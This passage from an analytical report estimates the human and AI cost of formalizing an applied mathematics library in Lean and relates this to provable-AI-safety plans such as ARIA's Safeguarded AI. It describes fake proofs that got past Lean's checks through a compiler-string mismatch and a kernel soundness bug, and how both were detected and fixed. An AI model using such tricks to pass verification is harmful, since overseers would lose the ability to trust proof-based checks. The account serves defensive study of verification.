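The errors in the audits also have more ordinary causes, such as an agent missing a condition at the end of a long definition or proving seven cases instead of the general one. Better models and better checks could reduce such errors, and the impossibility result sets no minimum rate for them. The measured rates of 18 to 42 per cent are more useful for planning, though they come from models that were already several months old by late 2026.

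### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. In November Buzzard responded with four questions that people should ask before trusting such code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them, and they amount to the following tests:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
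4. Does a second, independent kernel accept it?

Checking that a formal statement says what was meant can be hard even for experts, because its meaning depends on all the definitions it builds on. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions a reader would need to check.

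Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to think the other papers would fail the tests, but many had not yet been tested.

Compiling is simple in principle but can require a lot of hardware. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's Fermat proof, and he declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him one with 500 gigabytes. He also recommends isolating AI-written code before running it, since it could in theory delete files.

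The axiom test catches a different sort of trick. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a fake proof a few lines long. It exploited a mismatch between how Lean's logic and its compiled code handle text strings. The kernel was not at fault, and listing the proof's axioms in Lean revealed an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler. The Lean team fixed the last of the problem within five days. The comparator tool automates this kind of check. According to Reservoir, users put the target theorem in one file and the proposed solution in another, and specify which axioms they allow.

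Artificial Wasteland, a website with 26 Lean files behind its pages, applied the four questions to its own material. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. In this small, self-selected example, mismatches between words and code were far more common than errors in logic.

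### Bugs in Lean's kernel

A kernel with a soundness bug can accept a proof of something false. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When one data type contains another, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. If a parameter of the outer type did not appear in that type's data, the helper type omitted the parameter and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could then produce a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

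Kiran Gopinathan reduced the fake proof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean normally checks the expression before it reaches the kernel. An attacker had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

A separate checker called nanoda should have caught the fake proof, but a week-old version also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) therefore advised anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update both programs.

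It was one of several bugs that summer, some of which AI systems helped find. Patrick Hulin had found another with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean team fixed it on 22 July (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). An OpenAI researcher then used a cybersecurity model to look for more. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the resulting fixes, including one for a bug that also affected users of comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda also accepted the false proof that a further bug allowed.

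Opinions differ on how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes the OpenAI researcher had found. The researcher was deliberately looking for bugs, so this result doesn't quite address Paulson's point about real proofs, but it does show that two programs often have different weaknesses.

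The longer-term remedy is to verify the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a project through all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and it does not cover compiler bugs. To reduce the risk from such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the two versions match.

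*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the wave of kernel bugs as a short spike. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. For honest work, soundness bugs seem to be a much smaller problem than unfaithful statements. Several independent kernels can guard against soundness bugs automatically, but no comparable program exists for checking what a statement means.

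### How long people need to check a statement

Nobody seems to have published a record of how long each statement took to review. The closest records combine time spent reading with time spent on other work. This report calculated the hours in the table from the published totals, assuming eight hours a day and 250 days a year.

| Project | Amount of material | Human time | Average | Other work included |
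|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic textbook | 341 items | About 6 person-months | 3 hours an item | Rewriting about 30% of major definitions and theorems |
| Double rounding | 8 theorems | Nearly 2 workdays | 2 hours a theorem | Supervising the agent and correcting the paper |
| Bernstein's Goppa codes | 5.5 pages, in two proof assistants | Up to a week | Up to 7 hours a page | Writing a 25-page comparison |

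The best figure comes from the logic textbook because it covers a whole book. Feng and colleagues' experts all had graduate training in the subject and experience with Lean. They also spent their six months dealing with more than 600 recorded problems, so three hours is closer to the time needed to get an item right than to read it once. One textbook item usually corresponds to several Lean declarations, and each declaration took about 15 minutes on average. An unfamiliar statement can take much longer, as when experts spent weeks checking OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

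Many projects skip these audits. In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) used AI to formalize 14 papers on economics and computation, three of them only in part. Garg calls human checking of the translations the key bottleneck. People had reviewed 10 of the 293 statements, all in the same paper, and were uncertain about two of those. An AI judge had accepted 290, but it was the same kind of agent that had written the code, so both could easily have misunderstood a statement in the same way. At three hours a statement, reviewing the other 283 would take about five months of full-time work.

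Reviewers also need to know both the subject and Lean, and few people do. Garg admits not knowing whether the library's Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning by trial and error, is exactly right. Shared definitions would save effort, because once experts have checked a library's definition of convexity, for example, later reviewers can rely on it and read only what is new.

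Allowing three hours to check each statement in Meta's combinatorics textbook, instead of the 15 minutes assumed earlier, would raise the checking time from 11 to about 128 working days and cut AI's labour speedup from 50–240 times to 4–20 times.

People could read less by checking only the statements that an AI judge rejects. In the numerical analysis audit, that would have left 40 of the 95 statements to read. The experts agreed with all ten of the acceptances they checked, but such a small sample is still compatible with one acceptance in four being wrong. An error rate that high may be tolerable for minor lemmas in a library, where a later user will probably notice a weak result. But someone would still have to read every line of a safety specification and the definitions it uses.

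## An estimate for an applied library, worked through

This illustrative estimate assumes an applied library covering 15 subjects with one 500-page textbook each, or 7,500 pages, which is within the 5,000 to 16,000 pages estimated earlier for the applied core. Writing the library by hand would take between 34 and 220 person-years, depending on whose rate one uses. AI agents could write one of the same length for about $1.5 million, and possibly much less. The largest item of human work would then be checking that the main statements are faithful, which would take perhaps 1.5 to 12 person-years.

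### Writing it by hand

| Basis | Days per page | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Avigad and Harrison, an expert on a good day | 1–2 | 34–68 |
| Hales, a week per page | 5 | about 160 |
| Wiedijk's equation | 6.5 | about 220 |

Hales's figure assumes 46 working weeks a year, and the others assume 220 working days.

The estimates differ mainly in what they cover. Avigad and Harrison's covers one good day's work, Hales's covers a finished page, and Wiedijk's also includes later revisions. The two rates that Wiedijk averaged are far apart. At the rate Mizar users write a first version, the 7,500 pages would take about 107 person-years. With their later revisions the total is 160, and at the Nijmegen project's rate it is 264.

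The two higher rows are more realistic for an applied library, because the first definitions in a new subject usually need revising. They may still be too low. At the Kepler project's rate of 20 person-years for 300 pages, the library would take 500 person-years, though that project included new mathematics and a lot of computation. At the wage of 2,000 dollars a week assumed earlier, a person-year costs 92,000 dollars, so the work in the table would cost between 3 and 20 million dollars.

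### Paying AI agents to write it

Formalizing 7,500 pages would cost 1.5 million dollars at the 200 dollars a page that Gloeckle and colleagues estimated for their combinatorics textbook. The savings they expect from better organization would reduce this to between 150,000 and 500,000 dollars. The library would be about 2 million lines of Lean, a little smaller than Mathlib is now.

A newer project on an applied subject suggests that the lower figures are realistic once the groundwork exists. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li et al., 2026) used agents to formalize 20 research papers on optimization, 411 pages in all. The agents wrote 270 lines of code a page, close to the 260 for the combinatorics book, but used only about 5.4 million tokens a page, compared with 167 million for Meta's agents.

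Bai and colleagues give no price, but the itemized bill for Garg's formalization of economics papers came to about 16,400 dollars for 22.8 billion tokens. The average was only 72 cents per million tokens because 97 per cent of them were text the supplier had stored from earlier turns. The optimization papers would have cost about 4 dollars a page at that average, or about 27 dollars a page at the full input price on Garg's bill. At these rates, the whole library would cost between 30,000 and 200,000 dollars.

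That is probably too optimistic for a new subject. Before starting on the papers, Bai and colleagues built a supporting library from part of a textbook on convex analysis and from earlier formalizations of optimization. The token counts exclude this work and the final tidying of the proofs. Formalizing fifteen textbooks would mostly be groundwork of this kind. Agents also tend to leave textbooks unfinished, as Meek and colleagues' system did with its numerical analysis book, and the statements they leave are likely to take more work than average.

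Cheaper models could lower the cost, but not in proportion to their price. *LeanFlow* (2026), a study of another agent system, puts the cost of running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on university hardware at 0.48 Swiss francs per million input tokens and 1.44 per million output tokens. At those rates, the tokens for Meta's combinatorics book would cost about 41,000 francs, even with no discount for stored text. But a different model may need more tokens for the same work. In a test on three of the optimization papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proved everything that GPT-5.6-Terra did but used 3.4 times as many tokens.

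### How long it would take

The combinatorics book took a week to formalize. With enough computing power, agents could formalize 15 independent books in the same time, but they would need 15 weeks if each book depended on the one before. Applied subjects fall in between. Stochastic control, for example, depends on stochastic processes, which depend on probability, but numerical analysis can be formalized at the same time as all three. The middle row of the table assumes five stages of three books each.

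If people check each book before agents build on it, review takes most of the calendar time. The last column assumes five reviewers for each book, working 37 hours a week and spending between half an hour and four hours on each of its 340 target statements.

| Arrangement | Agents alone | Reviewers needed at once | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 books in parallel | 1 week | 75 | 2–8 weeks |
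| Five stages of three books | 5 weeks | 15 | 10–42 weeks |
| One book after another | 15 weeks | 5 | 29–125 weeks |

The first row is unrealistic because it requires 75 people who know both Lean and an applied subject. The work in the other two could take less time if people checked the statements before the agents proved them. Meta's agents wrote their first versions of the statements for almost nothing, and Anthropic's Fermat run showed that agents can use a theorem before anyone has proved it. So agents could write the statements for all 15 books first, have people correct them, and then prove everything in parallel.

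Some statements would still change later. Bai and colleagues froze each statement before proving began, but let an agent add assumptions if repeated proof attempts failed, so their reviewers worked from the final versions. A project that checked statements early would have to recheck any that changed.

### How much reading is left for people

At 340 target statements per book, the library would have 5,100. Assuming 1,700 working hours a year, half an hour per statement comes to 1.5 person-years, and four hours per statement comes to 12. The three hours per item that experts spent on the logic textbook would give 9 person-years. One person supervising the agents full time for 15 weeks would add only a third of a person-year.

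The number of statements could easily be higher. Meta's later library of 26 textbooks has nearly one target per page, and the optimization papers have 1.2, compared with 0.68 in the combinatorics book. At 1.2 per page, there would be about 9,000 statements to check. Bai and colleagues also had two experts review every paper, and doing the same here would roughly double the hours.

Reading everything would take far longer. The combinatorics book has 5,900 declarations, so 15 such books would have 88,500, which would take 26 person-years to read at half an hour each. The book's density seems typical, since both it and the 26-textbook library have about 11 declarations per page. The library has more than 45,000 declarations in total, according to slides hosted by the French research network Groupe Calcul (2026).

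Most declarations are helper lemmas, and a misworded helper can't make a target theorem false once Lean has checked the proof. A reviewer therefore needs to read only the target statements and every definition they depend on. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that extracts this reading list automatically by separating what a statement mentions from what its proof uses.

The list of definitions to check may be fairly short. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) reports a library with roughly 240 definitions in 80,700 lines. At that density, 2 million lines would contain about 5,900 definitions, and checking them at half an hour each would add 1.7 person-years.

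### What AI reviewers could take over

AI reviewers have improved, at least in subjects with good groundwork. After agents checked and repaired the optimization statements, human experts judged 473 of 494 (96 per cent) to be faithful. In the numerical analysis audit, an AI judge found that only 58 per cent of the statements matched the book. The two projects used different models and standards, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

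A 4 per cent error rate would still leave about 200 wrong statements among the 5,100. If a safety specification relied on 30 library definitions, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be over 70 per cent.

One of the 21 errors shows what the AI checker missed. A paper remarks that, "by a similar argument", a certain system converges in a stronger sense if the space has a particular property. The agent wrote a theorem that never mentions the system. The theorem assumes the property and concludes the same property, so its proof is a single word. The checker accepted it, perhaps because the formula for the property was correct.

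Automatic tests catch few errors of this kind. *ProofPatch* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing Lean statements, evaluates tests for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and assumptions the proof doesn't need. The stricter version flagged 47 statements, only two of them wrongly, but the tests found only 5 to 8 per cent of all unfaithful statements. The rest were consistent and true but didn't match the source, which only someone comparing the two could notice.

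An AI judge that reads the source can reduce the review further. If it rejected 42 per cent of the statements, as in the numerical analysis audit, and people read only those, the review would shrink to between 0.6 and 5 person-years. But because the judge and the writer can make the same mistakes, *M2F* (2026) uses AI reviewers only to sort statements and leaves acceptance to a human expert.

Human review can also be wrong. The expert who audited M2F's statements asked for no changes, but Meek and colleagues' judge later marked a quarter of M2F's released statements as different. The judge's verdicts on M2F are weak evidence, though, and the disagreement is hard to settle because M2F's early runs did not record each statement's audit.

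*Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) proposes using separate AI agents to understand the argument, formalize it, enforce guidelines and suggest improvements. This seems a sensible way to save human time on everything except the definitions that a safety specification can use.

### Merging fifteen books into one library

The sum so far covers 15 separate projects. Duplicate definitions were already a problem within Meta's single book. With fifteen books, there are 105 pairs that could define a shared concept differently, and a proof about a noisy, digitally controlled tank would need compatible definitions from probability, control theory and numerical analysis.

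Agents can do some of the merging. Bai and colleagues have one that looks for definitions appearing in several papers and proposes a shared version. For example, two papers had each defined the same way of enlarging an operator. Within a single textbook, Meek and colleagues found that fewer than half of the links between results appeared as direct references in the Lean code. In 24 of the 30 missing links they inspected, the agent had used a suitable Mathlib lemma instead, which limits the waste.

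Choosing good definitions is harder to automate. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, studied a largely agent-written formalization of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. The first version had no unproved steps, but an expert found serious problems with its definitions, its generality and how other code could use it. After a revision and a second expert review, Ilin and Nugent concluded that the agents were good at fixing local faults that a machine could check, but still poor at choosing definitions and designing an interface for later users.

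Putting the library into Mathlib would be slow. At Mathlib's recent rate of growth, adding two million lines would take nearly five years, and its backlog is growing. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open contributions in August 2025, and by mid-2026 there were more than 2,600. AI reviewers may not be ready to clear the backlog. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark built from Mathlib's review history, reports that language models and coding agents struggle to distinguish contributions that are ready to merge from those that merely compile.

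Nobody seems to have published how many hours this work takes. If a person could review and rework 500 lines a day, which is only a guess, 2 million lines would take about 18 person-years. That is more than the upper estimate for checking the target statements, so merging could take more labour than anything else if all the project's code had to meet Mathlib's standards.

The alternative is to keep the library separate from Mathlib. On Lean Zulip (2026), the community's chat forum, Johan Commelin argued that AI-written code often looks more useful and polished than it is. He wants projects outside Mathlib to test it in real use first. In another Lean Zulip (2026) thread that month, a participant asked what would eventually go wrong if AI systems extended and maintained a copy of Mathlib by themselves, with enough money to keep them running. The participant had the impression that many people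 thought this was a bad idea, but could not find a coherent argument against it. A separate library would avoid most of the 18 person-years of work, but its users would have to deal with any poor definitions.

### Upkeep

Lean has a new release every month, and changes to Lean or Mathlib can break existing proofs. Mathlib reduces the breakage by keeping old names working for several months after a change. Larger changes take much more work. When Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, the community needed ten months to convert about a million lines, even with an automatic translator. Contributors left more than 5,000 notes marking awkward workarounds, and about 1,500 remained two years later.

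The Fermat proof gives a rough idea of what it would cost to maintain an AI-written library. Suppose every monthly upgrade broke 19 per cent of the applied library's files, as one upgrade did to the Fermat proof, and repairing a file cost a tenth as much as writing it. Each upgrade would then cost about 28,000 dollars and a year of upgrades about 340,000, so total upkeep would exceed the original 1.5 million dollars in the fifth year. Both assumptions are guesses, and upgrading once or twice a year would probably cost less.

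Staying on an old version of Lean indefinitely is risky for safety work. According to Trail of Bits, the bug behind the fake Fermat proof affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Bai and colleagues' corpus uses a test release of version 4.30.0, which came out before the fix.

Upgrades also affect the human checks, because someone may have approved a statement before a definition it depends on changed. Tools like ProofPatch are meant to track which reviews are still valid. Mayeux would like a central database to record the source of each formal result and which journal confirmed that the result matches its source. Without such records, people might have to repeat part of the 1.5 to 12 person-years of work after every major revision.

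### What the textbooks leave out

The statistics library shows that applied subjects have missing prerequisites too, since a substantial part of its 80,700 lines is general probability, measure theory and analysis that Mathlib lacked. The calculation above leaves out such prerequisites. Multiplying the page count by two or three to account for them, as suggested earlier, would raise the AI bill to between 3 and 4.5 million dollars and the checking time to between 3 and 36 person-years.

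The sum also excludes domain models, such as the measured cooling rate of a particular tank. Each new kind of plant would add the cost of new measurements, whereas the library is mostly a one-time cost.

### Which inputs matter most

Each row in the ranking below changes one input from a central case. The central case has 7,500 pages, 5,100 target statements, one reviewer spending two hours on each statement, and agents costing 200 dollars a page. It leaves out merging and upkeep. Checking takes 6 person-years, and the total cost is about 2.1 million dollars, including reviewers' pay at 92,000 dollars a year. The rows are ordered by their effect on human work, measured as the ratio of the high figure to the low one.

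| Input | Range | Human work, person-years | Total cost, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of mathematics | 4,800–48,000 pages | 4–38 | 1.3–13 |
| Time to check a statement | 0.5–4 hours | 1.5–12 | 1.6–2.6 |
| What people read | Targets only, or every declaration at half an hour | 6–26 | 2.1–3.9 |
| Merging by people | None, or 500 lines a day | 6–24 | 2.1–3.7 |
| Reviewers per statement | 1–2 | 6–12 | 2.1–2.6 |
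| Target statements per page | 0.68–1.2 | 6–11 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Price of AI agents | $20–500 a page | 6 | 0.7–4.3 |

The top row ranges from 12 books of 400 pages to 40 such books plus prerequisites that triple the page count. It has the largest effect on both labour and money, but the weakest evidence, because the number of books is a judgement. The price of AI agents has the second-largest effect on money and no effect on human work. If the agents were free, the central case would still cost about 550,000 dollars, all of it for reviewers.

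The range in the second row would be the easiest to narrow. A team could have agents formalize one control theory textbook and log how long people spend on each statement, which none of the published projects seems to have done. Four experts checked 494 statements for the optimization papers but did not report their hours, which would have helped narrow the range.

The inputs are also probably correlated. A subject that Mathlib covers poorly has more missing prerequisites, costs more per page and probably produces more errors, so each statement takes longer to check. If the amount of mathematics, the checking time, the number of reviewers and the number of statements per page were all at the top of their ranges, checking alone would take about 270 person-years. That is more than Wiedijk's equation gives for writing the original 15 books by hand, but writing 48,000 pages at his rate would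 take about 1,400 person-years.

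## What the estimates mean for provable-safety timelines

An applied library would shorten only the part of the work that consists of formalizing known mathematics, so provable safety could still be more than a year away even if AI agents could fill the library within a year or so. A verified firewall needs little of that mathematics, and most of the difficulty in a biology lab has other causes. The library would help most with machines such as tanks, batteries and power grids, which engineers already describe with equations they trust.

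### What else has to be true

Getting from "the library can be filled by date X" to "provable safety is possible by date Y" takes several assumptions:

- Textbooks already contain the missing mathematics, and its formal version is faithful.
- Someone can write a world model whose errors are small or bounded.
- Someone can state in the model's terms which outcomes count as harm.
- Someone can find a proof for the actual controller, which may contain a neural network.
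- The people who run the machine choose the verified controller over an unverified rival.
- All of this happens before the AI systems that need guarantees become dangerous.

Estimates of formalization work apply almost entirely to the first assumption. The next two also take work to satisfy in a real project, but the tank example made them easy by design, since it used one equation with invented numbers as its model and defined harm as a temperature of 80 °C or more.

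### Speeding up one part of a job

Suppose library work is a share f of a whole project and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Library's share of the work | Library 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
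| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If formalization's share is 0.3, making it instant would help little more than making it 10 times faster. In the sphere packing project, Gauss made the last stage 146 times faster but the whole project only about twice as fast, which fits the formula.

Nobody seems to have published f for a safety proof, but an example shows how much it can vary. Suppose writing the library by hand takes 160 person-years, as it would at Hales's rate, and modelling and verifying one plant takes 20, the same as the first seL4 proof. For the first plant, f is 160/180, or 0.89. If agents reduce the human work on the library to 6 person-years of checking, the total falls about sevenfold, from 180 person-years to 26. For fifty different plants, it falls only from 1,160 to 1,006, because each plant still needs its own 20. Writing the library faster could therefore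 bring the first such proof forward by years but have little effect on when such proofs become routine.

AI will presumably speed up other parts of the work too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that library work and proof search each take 30 per cent of a project's time and become 100 times faster. Modelling takes 20 per cent and becomes twice as fast, while writing the specification takes the other 20 per cent and doesn't speed up. The whole project then goes 3.3 times as fast, and writing the specification takes about two thirds of the new total time.

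### ARIA's original plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based a funding programme, Safeguarded AI, on assumptions like these. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, puts its budget at £59 million. Dalrymple's original thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed using frontier AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within limits the gatekeeper could verify. The programme had three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection.

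| Area | Task | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A language and software for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world |
| Machine learning | Adapting frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train verifiable controllers | Verified systems can't compete economically |
| Applications | Two to four teams building products for specific tasks | Nobody would use verified systems |

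ARIA planned to fund theory first, then small studies of what users needed, then machine learning, and then most of the software. Dalrymple had originally put applications last but moved them forward after hearing that the programme had to understand users' needs early. By its end, the programme was to produce "a compelling proof-of-concept demonstration, in at least one narrow domain". Candidate domains included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains.

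The goal of the theory stage went beyond formalizing textbooks to developing a common language for differential equations, Markov processes, hybrid systems and several other kinds of model, so that a model of an epidemic could feed into a model of the power grid. An early list of research questions includes whether one general theory of noisy hybrid systems can extend to partial differential equations, which formalizing existing books would not answer. A proof about several interacting systems might depend on the answer, although a proof about a single tank does not.

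Under the thesis, the programme would also avoid applications that lack scientific consensus, involve phenomena that are hard to measure, or are extremely sensitive to initial conditions. Suitable problems would be difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. ARIA thus chose applications for which the assumption about world models was most likely to hold.

### How many years the original thesis allowed

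Dalrymple used a simple game to explain why it matters how long the research takes. Two competitors each decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the research is finished. While they hold back, they earn only a fraction of what unconstrained AI would bring in. The thesis marks three points on a chart. The last column of the table shows how much of the long-run value a competitor keeps at the thesis's discount rate of 5.33 per cent a year.

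| | Years of research | Earnings meanwhile, compared with unconstrained AI | Long-run value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 17–20% | 66–68% |

In the game, if the research takes no more than about 14 years, it is rational for each side to hold back as long as the other does too. If it takes between 14 and 25 years, both sides would gain from joint restraint, but each has an incentive to break it. If it takes more than 25 years, neither side wants restraint.

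By the partial-speedup formula, if formalization were 100 times faster and accounted for 30 per cent of the 30 years, about 21 years would remain. The same speedup alone would bring the total below 14 years only if formalization accounted for at least 54 per cent of the work. These thresholds are rough, because the 30-year figure reflects what people believed in 2024 and the game's other inputs are the thesis's "minimally confident" choices, not estimates.

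### How faster AI changed the plan

By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning stage, which would have given £18 million to a single organization. ARIA had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the stage was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default".

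Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. One reason was that AI might change society sooner than expected, so the programme needed results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical engineering.

Dalrymple later became an adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, as the new director. The second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, by Ammann and dated May 2026, gives two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected, so the £18 million went to tools instead. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The lower chance of agreement undercuts the original argument about competitors,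 which depended on their agreeing to hold back.

The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It will start with cybersecurity and move on to physical systems as the tools mature. Ammann leaves open how fast that will happen and whether it will justify another call for applications in 2027.

The changes fit the partial-speedup formula. Once AI companies seemed likely to automate proof search anyway, ARIA moved its funding to other parts of the work. Much of the new work is on software that helps people write and audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

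The changes also make the applied library less relevant to the programme's first results. A proof about a firewall needs a model of the code, the network traffic and the attacker, but not the heat equation or stochastic calculus, so completing the library would do little to speed up that proof.

Dalrymple has also become more pessimistic about timing. Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026) reports that Dalrymple told The Guardian in January that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that people should therefore try to control and limit the damage. Much of the formalization evidence is newer than this warning, but it covers far more than formalization.

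### The case for a short timeline

Goldhaber and Omohundro are more optimistic. In mid-2024 they wrote in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as human PhDs in about two years. That forecast held up well. By September 2026, AI agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and shown that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up.

Goldhaber and Omohundro argue that people have known how to write provably correct software since a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, but that few programmers have the mathematical skill. They say AI can supply that skill by turning existing code and documents into formal versions and then generating verified replacements. The same methods should later work for chips and machines. They therefore advised people to prepare for future tools instead of building much with those of 2024. A safe controller for an industrial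 process might take a team a year in 2024, but two years later AI might produce a verified one in an afternoon, given a specification.

Other parts of their outlook have proved less accurate. In their hopeful scenario for 2025, groups would adapt an open AI model to rewrite existing software with proofs, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Even after its change of plan, ARIA was inviting teams to build individual verified components in eight-week sprints, with a separate team trying to break each one.

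In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 in a bet about a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has a design formally verified to resist mechanical picking and at least three copies of the lock exist. If both conditions are met, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock.

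At these odds, Goldhaber needs roughly a 9 per cent chance of winning to break even. Goldhaber later put the probability below 10 per cent because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months, not because theorems were missing. Mechanical engineering lacks formal models, but nobody had got far enough for this to delay them.

Another commenter accepted that AI would do most of the technical work but still expected the whole plan to need a five-to-ten-year effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commenter worried mainly that people would have to change how they work and replace physical infrastructure. Omohundro replied that programmers don't need to learn formal verification and only have to realize that it matters and ask AI for it. But Omohundro also suspected that big changes would come only after AI caused disasters. If so, knowing when the library will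 be finished helps little in predicting when people will use verified systems.

### Proofs about neural networks

Even with a good model and specification, someone has to prove that the controller meets them. If the controller is a large neural network, a basic method is to track the range of possible values through every step of the calculation. These ranges can grow much too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI* warned that the bounds for a large language model would be too wide to be informative.

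Omohundro answered that nobody needs to verify the large model, because one can instead require it to write a small program or control policy, along with a proof that this meets the safety requirements. The tank's gate is similar, since its proof holds whatever the AI system behind it does. The commenter replied that requiring such proofs for every potentially dangerous use would make AI hopelessly uncompetitive.

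Ammann is betting on a middle course in which AI searches for a certificate, such as a barrier function, that a small trusted program can check. The library helps here because one general theorem about barrier functions can apply to many controllers. But the AI still has to find a certificate for each controller, and the library doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

### Dickson's objection

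Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the hardest work is modelling the physical world and defining what counts as harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of existing practice, the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified some of its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely or that its transistors would work.

Dickson also considers a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make anything harmful. Deciding whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful may require predicting how a new virus would behave in a human body over several years. No mathematics library contains a model that can do this. Omohundro replied that the proof could cover a much simpler property, for example that the machine makes only sequences a regulator has digitally signed. That proof is feasible, but the regulator still has to judge which sequences are harmful.

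Omohundro replies more broadly that physics and engineering already have precise models. Physicists have well-tested laws for everyday conditions, and mechanical engineers have equations, design rules and tables of material properties. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro describes engineers' rules as "already quite formal", but admits that an adversary could tamper with how a steel beam is made, so that the usual equations no longer describe it.

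*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a sound model may give only an upper limit of 50 °C for a temperature, without predicting its value. Runtime monitors can then detect measurements that the model rules out and hand control to a simpler backup system.

Suppose nobody knows the tank's exact cooling rate, but tests show that it always lies between 0.08 and 0.12 per minute. Grönwall's inequality still gives a guarantee if the proof uses the slowest rate. At that rate, the tank could settle at 90 °C with the heater at 70 per cent, so the gate must keep the heater just below 60 per cent. If the true rate is 0.1, allowing for the slowest rate means that the liquid settles at about 68 °C instead of 76 °C.

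If the tests couldn't rule out a cooling rate of zero, the gate could never let the heater run indefinitely, even at its lowest setting, so the model would be sound but useless. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expects this outcome for most interesting systems and calls the opposite claim "risible". That seems too pessimistic for a tank, where a few days of testing could narrow the range of possible cooling rates. It is more convincing for people, and a commenter on the same piece asks how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids AI from exploiting it.

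### What each side would have to concede

After the formalization runs of 2026, sceptics can no longer count the labour of writing formal mathematics as a lasting obstacle. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving theorems but expected major AI support for formal verification to come only with superintelligence, if at all. Yet agents have already formalized whole textbooks, and at the prices worked out above, an applied library would cost a few million dollars. The sceptics' argument about models and specifications still stands, because none of these runs involved measuring a machine or defining harm.

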